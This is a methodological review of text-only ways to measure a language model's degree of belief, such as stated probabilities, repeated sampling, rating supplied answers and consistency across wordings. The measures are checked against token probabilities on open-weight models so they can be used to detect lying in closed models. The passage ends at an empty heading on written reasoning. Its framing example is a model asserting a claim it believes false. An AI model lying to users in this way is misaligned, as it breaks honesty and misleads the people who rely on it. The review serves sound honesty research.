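# Validating text-only measures of belief on open-weight language models before using them on closed models

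## Why can a closed model's beliefs not be read from its token probabilities?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. At each step, it computes the probability of every possible next piece of text. These probabilities offer a direct way to measure what a model "believes". If someone asks a model whether a statement is true, the probability of the answer "True" can serve as the model's degree of belief in the statement. One use for this measure is studying lying, since nobody can show that a model lied without first establishing what it believed.

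Researchers' access to a model's token probabilities depends on how the developer released it. Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight model*, such as those in the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, and compute the probability of any text in any context. The developer of a *closed model*, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the parameters private. Users send requests through an API (application programming interface), which returns text and sometimes a few token probabilities. When the API returns only text, researchers need a *text-only measure*, which estimates belief only from the words the model generates. They can test such a measure on open-weight models by comparing its estimates with the probabilities.

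### One question, two kinds of evidence

The pieces of text that a model handles are *tokens*: short words, parts of longer words, punctuation marks. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, set out the standard account of how a model picks one. The model first computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the program draws the next token at random according to them. If z_i is the logit of token i, the chance of drawing that token is

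P(i, T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the *temperature*, a setting that makes the draw more or less random. The *logprob* of a token is the logarithm of its probability at T = 1.

Suppose a researcher asks a model, "The Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. True or False?", and the model gives probability 0.80 to "True", 0.15 to "False" and 0.05 to other tokens. The logprobs for "True" and "False" are then about −0.22 and −1.90. If the researcher ignores the other tokens, "True" has 0.80 / 0.95 ≈ 0.84 of the remaining probability, and the researcher can take 0.84 as the model's degree of belief in the statement.

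One run yields only the word "True", which a model with 0.99 on "True" would almost always write as well. Repeating the prompt helps. At T = 1, a hundred runs should give "True" about 80 times, give or take 4. This share is the *sampled frequency*, and it depends on the temperature. At T = 0.5 the same model writes "True" in about 96 runs out of 100, and as T approaches 0 it writes "True" every time. The researcher can also ask the model how likely the statement is to be true. The reply, perhaps "90%", is a *stated probability*. It need not match the 0.84, because the model generates the characters "90%" token by token, like any other text. How closely the two match has to be measured.

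### Why a test for lying needs a belief measure

A model that answers "True" when asked whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon is wrong, but it may still be honest. The claim is a popular misconception, which the model could have learned from its training text. Suppose a second model gives the claim a probability of 0.03 when a researcher asks neutrally, but writes "True" when instructed to promote tourism. Its answer is the same false one, but it also contradicts the model's own belief, which is what people ordinarily mean by a lie.

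Checking answers against the facts measures accuracy. To measure lying, a researcher needs to know what the model asserts in the situation under study and, separately, how strongly it believes that assertion. The MASK benchmark, a test of honesty in language models, uses this distinction between assertion and belief. Comparing the two can also reveal when a model asserts something true that it believes is false.

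A *belief measure* here is any procedure that assigns a model a degree of belief in a statement. This definition leaves open whether models have beliefs as people do. The measure must still be accurate enough to tell the two models above apart, since a poor one will count errors as lies or the reverse.

### What providers return

Even a provider that returns token probabilities returns only some of them. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page describes one setting that returns the log probability (logprob) of each token in the model's output and another that adds up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. Neither setting gives the researcher the logprob of a text they choose. If the model answers "True" and "False" is on the list, the researcher gets both logprobs. If "False" is not on the list, the researcher learns only an upper limit on its probability, which is about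 0.0001 when the lowest logprob listed is −9. If the model opens with "That is a common misconception", the list at the first position may contain neither answer.

OpenAI's larger restriction is that its recent models return logprobs only when reasoning is turned off. Reasoning is hidden text that a model can generate before it answers, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how much it generates. The value "none" turns it off. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.4 supports logprobs only at "none". Requests for logprobs at any other effort fail on both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2, and all such requests fail on the older GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* likewise tells developers to remove the logprob settings unless effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, so they return no logprobs. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have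 it, which suggests that they return logprobs at "none", though OpenAI does not say so explicitly.

The newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, probably don't return token probabilities at any setting. OpenAI notes in its guide to reasoning models that both reject requests with effort set to "none". If the GPT-6 rule carries over, that is the only setting at which they could return token probabilities.

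In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, several users report that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the logprob of the chosen token but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. Without the alternatives, a researcher who sees a probability of 0.80 on "True" can't tell how much of the remaining 0.20 is on "False". The error looks more like a fault than a policy. One user later received 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, though the same request still failed on GPT-5.4 mini.

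Google first gave access to Gemini's token probabilities and then seems to have withdrawn it. In July 2025, Dong (2025) announced for Google in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that the Gemini API on Vertex AI, the company's cloud platform, would return the probabilities of the chosen token and its top alternatives. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro returned logprobs and that Google withdrew them at Gemini 3.1 Pro. Posts on Google's developer forum fit this account. A user in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* describes requests that worked on the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro and then began to fail with the message that the model does not support logprobs. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, received none from either model but did from Gemini 2.5 Flash.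 Someone replied in that thread that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models" and that this was intended. It is unclear whether that person spoke for Google, so the evidence that Google withdrew logprobs is weaker for 3.6 Flash than for 3.1 Pro. Access is not entirely reliable on 2.5 Flash either, since another user, in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, lost its logprobs from one day to the next.

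For Anthropic the answer is short. Claude has never returned logprobs, according to Hsiao.

| Models | Token probabilities | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Probably not | Inference from documentation |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Documentation |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | With reasoning off | Implied by documentation |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 | With reasoning off | Documentation |
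| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | No | Documentation |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4o | Yes | Published experiments |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes, when tested | Published experiment |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reports conflict | Forum posts |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | Published experiment, forum posts |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Apparently not | Forum posts |
| Claude | No | Published experiment |

In late 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent a one-letter prompt to all 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, where an endpoint is one provider's copy of one model. They got a valid response from 710. When they repeated the request and asked for logprobs, 164 of the 710 (23%) returned them. Most providers returned 20 per token, xAI returned 8, and Fireworks AI and Azure returned 5. The 23% is not the share of closed models that return logprobs, because many of the 164 endpoints served open-weight models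 and several providers may offer the same one. But the results show that a hosted copy of an open-weight model can return as little information about its probabilities as a closed model, so a researcher who wants them may have to run the model on their own machines.

One possible reason for providers to withhold logprobs is secrecy. Chauvin and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers used logprobs to recover hidden prompts and to infer parts of a closed model's internal structure. This may explain Google's change, but that is a guess.

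Even when a closed model returns logprobs, they can be noisy. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and saw the logprob of a given token fluctuate around an average. The causes include differences between machines and the other requests the server is processing at the same time, so it is safer to average the logprobs over several requests.

The second caution matters more. An OpenAI logprob from a recent model describes that model with reasoning switched off, while GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna reason at medium effort by default. With reasoning on, the answer depends on the hidden text r that comes before it:

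P("True") = Σ_r P(r) · P("True" | r)

A logprob read at the answer of a single run would give only P("True" | r), and once the reasoning has settled on "True", that probability may be near 1 regardless of how often the model answers "True" across runs. Repeated sampling estimates the full sum over chains of reasoning. However, OpenAI also requires developers to omit the temperature setting when reasoning is on, so the researcher gets a sampled frequency at whatever temperature the service applies.

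### The two-step strategy and its assumptions

Researchers work around the missing probabilities in two steps. First, for each of a set of statements, they compute a *reference reading* on some open-weight models, such as the 0.84 above, and collect a text-only score, such as the stated 90%. They then check the *agreement* between the two, meaning how closely the measures match on the same model and questions, whether or not the model is right. They may also fit a *correction map*, a function that turns a text-only score into an estimate of the reference reading. Second, they give the same prompts to a closed model and use its text-only score, corrected or not, as an estimate of the reading they cannot take. If a stated 90% tends to go with a reading of 0.84 on the open models, a closed model that writes "90%" would get a corrected estimate of 0.84.

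The first step is best done on a fixed copy of each model. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 hosted endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. If the reading is taken from a hosted model one week and the text is collected the next, the two may come from different models.

The two-step strategy bases every score for Claude on text that Claude generated, and uses open models only to learn how the measure behaves. It is easily confused with a simpler strategy, which uses an open-weight model's probabilities in place of the closed model's own. The simpler strategy would estimate Claude's belief about the Great Wall from the probability that, say, a Llama model gives to the statement. That estimate goes wrong whenever the two models have learned different things.

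That knowledge is useful under two assumptions. One is that the reference reading is a fair measure of belief. Agreement cannot establish this, because two measures can agree and both be wrong. For example, a model instructed to affirm every statement may put 0.99 on "True" and also write "99%" because of the instruction, whatever it believes. Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. Hsiao points to recent work on the internals of open-weight models which suggests that stated confidence carries information absent from the token probabilities. If that is right, some of the mismatch between the two may come from errors in the reference reading, and a correction map would then discard good information.

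The other assumption, *transfer*, is that agreement found on the open models also holds for the closed model. The closed model may be larger, and its provider may have used different *post-training*, the training that follows next-word prediction and teaches a model to follow instructions, to reason and to state its confidence in a certain style. Researchers cannot test transfer directly on a model that returns no logprobs.

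A measure validated on one model may not work as well on another, even when the same company made both. Hsiao had four OpenAI models that return logprobs (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) grade machine-written summaries, and scored their judgments from token probabilities and from stated confidence. With a prompt that warned against overconfidence and made the model argue both sides, stated confidence matched expert ratings steadily better from older to newer models. The match for the probability-based score went up and down. So the standing advice to prefer token probabilities, which rested mostly on older models, no longer held on the newer ones. This evidence on transfer is indirect, because Hsiao compared each score with human ratings rather than with the other score, used a grading task rather than factual statements, and used different prompts for the two scores. But the relative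 quality of the two scores changed within a single model family in about two years, and a downloadable Llama presumably differs more from Claude than these models differ from each other.

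## Which measures of belief use text alone?

Researchers can measure a model's beliefs from its text alone. They can ask the model for the probability of one answer, or for probabilities over several. They can ask it a question repeatedly and count how often it gives each answer. They can show it an answer and ask whether that answer is right. They can also ask the same question in several wordings and attribute a belief to the model only if its answers agree.

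### Stated probability

The simplest measure is to ask the model for a probability. A researcher might write, "From 0 to 100, how likely is it that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon?" and divide the number in the reply by 100. Another option is to let the model answer "True" or "False" and ask how confident it is, either in the same prompt or in a second one. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a prompt for each version. If the model answers "False", the researcher subtracts its confidence from 1, so 90% confidence in "False" is a belief of 0.10 in the statement.

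The main weakness of this measure is that models use very few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of the questions, but answered only 79% of those correctly.

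Models use only a few confidence values, which limits what a correction map can do. If a model writes "95" for two statements whose token probabilities are 0.84 and 0.99, the map must give both the same estimate. Still, the values help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct one had the higher stated confidence 74% to 88% of the time, depending on the model and counting ties as half.

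A coarser scale seems to help a little. Dai and Wang computed a ratio that equals 1 when a model's confidence captures all the available information about whether its answers are right. On a scale from 0 to 20, the ratio was 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick, compared with 0.92 and 0.82 on the usual scale. A scale from 0 to 5 did worse than both. Researchers should use the same scale on the open and closed models, since a correction map fitted on one scale may not work on another.

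Stated probabilities also vary from one reply to the next. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), estimates from GPT, Llama and DeepSeek models on four datasets had an average standard deviation of about 0.10 when the prompt was unchanged. Estimates under a second prompt, which specified mean squared error as the scoring rule, differed from those under the first by about 0.12 (root mean square). Chance could explain most of that difference, because two single replies with a standard deviation of 0.10 differ by about 0.14 on the same measure. Only the Llama model's difference, 0.22, looks clearly larger than that.

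Averaging reduces this variation. If the replies are independent, averaging 25 of them lowers the standard error from 0.10 to 0.02. It doesn't correct a habit that all the replies share, such as writing "95". Even so, in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), one stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of a belief inferred from many decisions, though only for the best models.

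A researcher can also ask the model to express its confidence in words, such as "likely" or "almost certain", and convert them to numbers. The safest way is to define each phrase in the prompt. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) does this with ten phrases, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). The researcher can then use the midpoint of the chosen phrase's range as the score.

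If the prompt doesn't define words such as "probably", someone has to interpret them afterwards, and a second model may be a poor choice for this. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave people and ten language models sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely that it will rain today" and asked how likely Sonia thinks it is. Seven of the models gave numbers similar to people's, but the models' numbers depended far more than people's on whether the statement was actually true. A model that converts another model's "probably" into a number may therefore let its own beliefs affect that number.

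*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a check for conversions between numbers and phrases. The researcher gives a model a number, asks for a phrase that describes it, and then asks the model what number the phrase means. If the model is given 70 and returns 85, either it uses too few distinct values or its two conversions are inconsistent.

### Stated distribution

A model that gives one probability may never consider other answers. An older remedy is to ask for its two best guesses with a probability for each, but the probabilities may be inconsistent. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) gives an example in which they add up to 110%.

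In their own prompt, they ask the model to list every possible answer with its probability and tell it that the probabilities must sum to 1. For open-ended questions, where nobody can list every answer, they add the option "None of the above". The researcher then reads the probability beside the answer of interest.

This prompt made the models much less overconfident. On multiple-choice questions, compared with asking for a single probability, it cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.263 to 0.136 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.425 to 0.202 for a small Qwen3 model. Each part of the prompt seems to matter. Without the rule that probabilities sum to 1, the gap rose to 0.223 for GPT-4.1 and 0.391 for the Qwen model. Without "None of the above", the Qwen model's gap on open-ended questions rose from 0.331 to 0.501.

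A researcher can instead leave out the rule and rescale the numbers afterwards. If a model gives 70% to "True" and 40% to "False", dividing each number by the total gives 0.64 and 0.36. Wang and colleagues found that this sometimes narrowed the gap further, to 0.109 for GPT-4.1 on multiple-choice questions. But on open-ended questions, the rescaled confidence was worse at separating GPT-4.1's right answers from its wrong ones.

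All these results compare confidence with correct answers, so they don't show whether a stated distribution matches the token probabilities more closely than a single stated number does. For a true-or-false statement, the two formats are nearly the same, since 70% for "True" implies 30% for "False". The distribution is more useful for a question with several plausible answers, such as which planet has the most moons.

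### Sampled frequency

A sampled frequency comes from n runs of the same prompt, each in a new conversation. The prompt should ask for only the answer, so the replies are easy to count. Otherwise someone has to decide whether "No", "It isn't" and "That's a myth" are the same answer.

The estimate has a sampling error that the researcher can calculate. If the model answers "True" with probability p and the runs are independent, the standard error of the sampled frequency is

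SE = sqrt(p(1 − p) / n)

At p = 0.9, 20 samples give a standard error of sqrt(0.09 / 20) ≈ 0.067. Reducing it to 0.02 takes 0.09 / 0.02² = 225 samples, or 625 at p = 0.5, where the error is largest.

The formula breaks down when every reply is the same. If a model answers "True" in 20 runs out of 20, putting 1 in place of p gives a standard error of zero, as if there were no uncertainty left. An exact bound is better. An answer with probability p stays absent from all n runs with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

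p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

An answer that never appears in 20 runs may still have a probability as high as 13.9%, the upper limit at a one-sided confidence level of 95%.

| Samples | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Standard error at p = 0.9 | Upper bound for an answer that never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.112 | 0.067 | 0.139 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 225 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| 625 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

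How much this matters depends on the question. Twenty samples will almost always distinguish the two models in the previous section, which had probabilities of 0.80 and 0.03 on "True" for the Great Wall claim. The first should answer "True" about 16 times and the second about once or not at all. It is much harder to rank statements that a model is fairly sure of. If a model has a probability of 0.95 on "True" for one statement and 0.99 for another, the probability that it answers "True" 20 times in a row is 0.36 for the first and 0.82 for the second, so the researcher will often see the same result for both.

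Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of exact bound on closed models in *Fighting Fire with Fire*. They altered the images in exam questions to make AI assistants choose a particular wrong answer, then asked Claude, Gemini and GPT models each selected question 30 times. If a model gave that wrong answer all 30 times, they could conclude that its probability of giving it was at least 0.90.

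Braun and colleagues' method assumes that the calls are independent and that the model stays the same throughout, so they call for a new estimate whenever the model version, prompt or settings change. They also warn against checking the result while collecting samples and stopping once it looks good, which can make the bound invalid.

Researchers can use an open-weight model to check directly how well sampling estimates token probabilities. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this with OLMo-7B in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, which presents a test of whether one model derives from another. They gave the model the first 16 tokens of each of 3 million passages from its training data and had it generate the next token up to 16 times. They estimated the probability of the original next token as the share of runs that produced it.

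They then compared the estimates with the true logprobs using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the items identically. The correlation was 0.71 with one sample per passage, 0.85 with four and 0.92 with 16. The result for one sample is surprisingly good, because one sample can only give an estimate of 0 or 1. The true probabilities probably differed so much between passages that even this crude estimate put many of them in the right order.

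The test is encouraging, but it may overstate how well sampling measures belief. OLMo-7B had no post-training, and the task was to continue ordinary text, where many different tokens can plausibly come next. A chat model that answers "True" or "False" may put almost all its probability on one of them for most statements, and then 16 samples will give many statements the same estimate. A high rank correlation also doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, only that their order is.

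### What sampling and stating each capture

Repeated sampling estimates how often the model gives each final answer under the provider's settings, including any hidden instructions and reasoning. The researcher can partly undo the effect of temperature if the temperature T is known, the answer is a single token, and the model does no reasoning first. The odds of "True" against "False" at temperature T are the odds at T = 1 raised to the power 1/T. A model with odds of 999 to 1 at T = 1 would have odds of about 32 to 1 at T = 2, so "False" should appear about three times in 100 runs instead of once in 1,000. But a high temperature also makes irrelevant tokens more likely.

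A stated probability adds the model's report about itself, which can differ sharply from what the model does when it answers repeatedly. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, instructed GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution in one reply, it correctly gave 0.70 and 0.30.

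The problem is widespread. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models to draw numbers from 15 distributions, with 1,000 separate requests for each. Ten of the models matched none of the distributions. *Sample What You Say* (2026) reports that larger models did no better than one with 1.5 billion parameters unless they were trained for the task. Jang and colleagues found a larger mismatch in chat models than in the same models before instruction tuning.

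Repeated calls to GPT-4o reveal so little because its top answer can score far above the next one. On some of the tasks, the gap between their logits was more than 14. With a gap of 14 and a temperature of 1, the second answer would appear about once in 1.2 million runs. A 70/30 split between the two answers would require a temperature of 14 / ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 17, but the API allows at most 2.

These experiments test whether a model can follow an instruction to answer at random, but researchers who measure belief don't give that instruction. In a second experiment, which is closer to ordinary questions, Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer opinion surveys as people of a given age, sex, income and so on. In 57% of the combinations of person and question, it gave the same answer in all 50 calls. They also asked it directly how the public's answers would be distributed. The direct estimate was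 about twice as close to the real survey results as the pooled role-play answers, with a total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) of 0.22 against 0.46.

So a model's text can contain information about uncertainty that its repeated answers don't show. It is less clear whether this holds for questions of fact, because the survey question asks about other people and its correct answer is a distribution. Suppose a model answers "True" to the Great Wall question in 100 runs out of 100 but states a probability of 70%. Its repeated answers are the better guide to what it will answer next time. The stated 70% may reflect real doubt or just a habit of writing moderate numbers, and the text alone isn't enough to tell which.

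### Rating a supplied answer

The researcher can also supply the answer and have the model judge it. One prompt in *Delusions of Large Language Models* gives a question and an answer, followed by "Is the above answer correct? (True / False)". On an open-weight model, the score is the probability of "True". On a closed model, the researcher can count how often it replies "True", or ask for a percentage or a phrase instead. Supplying the answer is convenient for studying lies because the researcher can use the exact claim a model made under pressure, as well as answers it would never give unprompted.

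The confidence a chat model reports in an answer depends on who appears to have given the answer. Each turn in a chat is marked as the user's or the model's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed the same answer in either the user's turn or the model's, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. They tested six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on multiple-choice exam questions.

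Every model was more confident in an answer when it was presented as the model's own. The average difference was 0.18 when the models gave percentages and 0.27 when they chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high". The probability of the token "true" rose by 0.16, so the effect is not limited to generated text. The researchers tested all four options for each question, including those the model would not have chosen, so the model's good reasons for its own choice can't fully explain the higher confidence.

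This is a serious source of error in a study of lying. If a model writes in a tourist advertisement that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and the researcher then asks in the same conversation how confident it is, the model may overstate its belief, which would make the lie look more like an honest mistake. It seems better to start a new conversation and put the claim in the user's turn, which also improved calibration in the experiment. But that could introduce a different bias if the model tends to agree with its users.

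No single correction for this effect will fit every model, because with percentages the difference was 0.015 for the larger Llama model but 0.354 for the larger Qwen model. It is also unclear how much the wording alone matters. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* labels an answer in its prompt "Your previous answer", whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues changed the turn in which the answer appeared.

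Models can also give high ratings to any answer they are shown. When the larger Qwen model rated each of the four options as a percentage, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.68. Only one option in four is correct, so a gap that large means the model gave high ratings to options that exclude one another. A researcher can detect this by having the model rate both "True" and "False" for the same statement. If it gives 90% to each, neither rating is much evidence of what it believes.

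### Several wordings

The last measure is based on the assumption that a model's belief should not change with the wording of a question. The researcher asks about the same fact in several ways, for example "Can people see the Great Wall from the Moon?" and "Is the Great Wall too narrow to see from the Moon?", and assigns a belief only if the answers are consistent. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses a check of this kind before it counts a statement as a lie, and reports that larger models pass it more often.

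The test shows whether the model has a belief and which one, but not how strong the belief is. Using more wordings makes the test stricter. Suppose a model answers each of three wordings independently, choosing "True" with probability p. It passes if all three answers agree, which happens with probability p³ + (1 − p)³. This is 0.91 at p = 0.97 and 0.52 at p = 0.80, so a model with a fairly strong belief fails about half the time. A model that is guessing (p = 0.50) passes 25% of the time. With five wordings, the guessing model passes only 6% of the time, but the model at p = 0.80 passes only 33% of the time.

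In practice the answers are not independent, because the wordings can share a bias. A model that tends to say "yes" will look consistent if "yes" affirms the claim in every wording. The two questions about the Great Wall avoid this, since a consistent model has to answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other. The wordings must also be about the same claim. If one uses "visible" and another uses "visible to the naked eye", a model can give different answers without contradicting itself.

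A variant never shows the statement to the model under test. For *Pander Score* (2026), two language models write a total of 32 prompts for each statement that resemble what real users might ask, and the model under test sees only these prompts. The instructions call for prompts that would draw detectably different responses from a model with a belief of 0.05 and one with a belief of 0.30. This could recover the degree of belief, which a simple consistency check discards, and it makes it harder for a model to give a rehearsed answer to a familiar claim. But a person or another model still has to convert the free-text replies into a number, and if a model does it, its own beliefs may affect the result, as they did in the experiments by Belem and colleagues.

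## Which token probability should serve as the reference on an open model?

A researcher can get the probability of any text in any context from an open-weight model, so they have to choose which text to score and what to put before it. The 0.84 for the Great Wall claim came from asking the model for "True" or "False" and considering only those two words as the first token of the reply. Other reasonable choices can give very different numbers for the same model and claim, and a text-only measure may agree with one of them but not another.

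### Three ways to read a belief

Let c be the *scoring context*, the text that precedes the answer when the researcher reads the answer's probability. Let p(t | c) be the probability, at temperature 1, that the next token after c is t.

When a question has a fixed set A of possible answers, such as "True" and "False" or the letters A to D, the usual reading is the first-token probability, rescaled so that the answers sum to 1:

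F(a) = p(a | c) / Σ_b p(b | c)

where b runs over all the answers in A. This reading is cheap, because the model doesn't have to generate any text, but it works only if the first token identifies the answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) gives an example where it doesn't: "Adam" begins both "Adam Smith" and "Adam Lambert".

For open-ended questions, the researcher can score the whole answer. If answer a consists of tokens t_1 to t_n, its *length-normalized probability* is the geometric mean of their probabilities:

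L(a) = [ p(t_1 | c) · p(t_2 | c, t_1) · … · p(t_n | c, t_1, …, t_(n−1)) ]^(1/n)

Without the exponent 1/n, L(a) would be the probability that the model writes exactly these tokens, which shrinks as answers get longer. The exponent makes long and short answers easier to compare, but L(a) is no longer the probability of any event. Suppose "Adam" has a probability of 0.9, and "Smith" and "Lambert" each have a probability of 0.5 after it. Both full names score sqrt(0.45) ≈ 0.67, so their scores add up to more than 1 even though they can't both be the answer.

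The third reading, P(True), comes from asking the model about an answer. The prompt c_a contains the question, the answer a and a request to say whether a is correct:

P(True) = p("True" | c_a) / [ p("True" | c_a) + p("False" | c_a) ]

P(True) has the same form as F, but the model judges the answer instead of producing it. The two are nearly the same for a statement such as the Great Wall claim, but can differ a lot for a question such as which planet has the most moons. A model that usually begins its answer with "The planet with the most moons is" will give "Saturn" a low probability as the first word, but may still give "True" a probability of 0.95 when asked whether "Saturn" is correct.

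### Spelling and opening words

A model may split its probability for one answer among several spellings, because "True", "true" and "True" with a leading space are usually different tokens. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, add up the probabilities of all tokens that stand for the same answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) instead takes the larger of the probabilities with and without the space. If the two spellings of "True" have 0.45 and 0.30 and "False" has 0.25, adding gives "True" 0.75, while taking the larger gives it 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25), or about 0.64. Adding seems better, because someone counting sampled replies would count both spellings as "True".

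Adding token probabilities together doesn't settle whether the prompt should end with a space. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares two setups on 15 models. In the first, the prompt ends in "Answer:" and a space, and the next token is the bare letter. In the second, the prompt ends in "Answer:", and the next token contains both the space and the letter. The second setup was more accurate for every model on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, by less than three percentage points. On another benchmark, the larger Qwen 2.5 model gained over 11%. The second setup also reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy for a small Gemma 3 model from 7.4 to 1.7 percentage points. Each model had the same knowledge in both setups, so the placement of a space can by itself noticeably change the reference probability.

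A bigger problem is that chat models often don't begin with the answer and may instead start with "Sure" or refuse. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this makes the first token misleading. It gave six Llama 2 and Mistral chat models multiple-choice questions and compared the option with the highest first-token probability to the option chosen in the written reply, which a trained classifier identified. On opinion questions, the two differed up to 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also tested a Gemma model.

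| Model | Mismatch between first token and written answer on MMLU |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% |

Refusals explained much, but not all, of the mismatch on opinion questions. In *My Answer is C*, an instruction to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for five of the six models. Giving an example of the format could skew the first-token method toward the letter in the example. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the method chose C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, compared with 32% under the single-letter instruction.

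The written answers were also more stable. In *Look at the Text*, Wang and colleagues shuffled the answer options and used entropy to measure how much each model's choice varied (0 means the choice never changes). For Llama 2 7B, entropy was 1.04 when the choice was read from the first token and 0.68 when it was read from the written answer. For Mistral 7B, whose first token usually matched its text, it was 0.52 with both methods. Llama 2 always opened with a space and Gemma usually opened with "Answer:", so they also tried reading a later token, but this made the token-based choice only slightly more stable.

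These models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the most likely first token on MMLU was an option letter. It was a letter in 85.9% of cases for Qwen 2 7B, but in only 27.6% for Mistral-Nemo 12B, 10.7% for Phi-4 and 9.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. A first token that is a letter may still not be the model's answer, since "A" can begin a sentence such as "A possible answer could be C".

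Rescaling hides how little probability the answers have. If "True" has 0.004, "False" has 0.001 and "The" has most of the rest, F("True") is 0.80, about what it would be if the next token were likely to be one of the answers. The rescaled value can still be useful. Llama 3.1 8B's highest-scoring letter was correct on 63.1% of the MMLU questions, although a letter was rarely its most likely first token. But the value describes replies that the model would almost never write, so a researcher should also report the total probability of the answers before rescaling.

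One remedy is to write the start of the model's reply. Cappelletti and colleagues inserted "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and read the next token. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the share of valid first tokens from 9.5% to 99.3% and the accuracy of the rescaled reading to 68.4%. For Phi-4, the share of valid tokens reached only 41.2%. Telling the model in the prompt to answer only with an option helped less and was less reliable.

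A prefix doesn't always make the reading stable. Ahnert and colleagues had ten newer open-weight models answer surveys as particular people, and presented the options in four ways, as letters or full text and in normal or reversed order. They measured consistency across the four with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. For their larger models, kappa was 0.27 with first tokens, 0.32 with the prefix "My answer is" and 0.76 when the model wrote freely and then classified its own reply. The task doesn't call for perfect consistency, because a short description of a person leaves doubt about their vote, but a kappa of 0.27 suggests the reading depends heavily on the format.

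A model can also give an opening token a high probability because it usually starts its answers that way. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), an instruction-tuned Gemma 4 model gave its most probable opening token an average probability of 0.995 on mathematics problems, but was about as accurate when forced to begin with other tokens.

### After written reasoning

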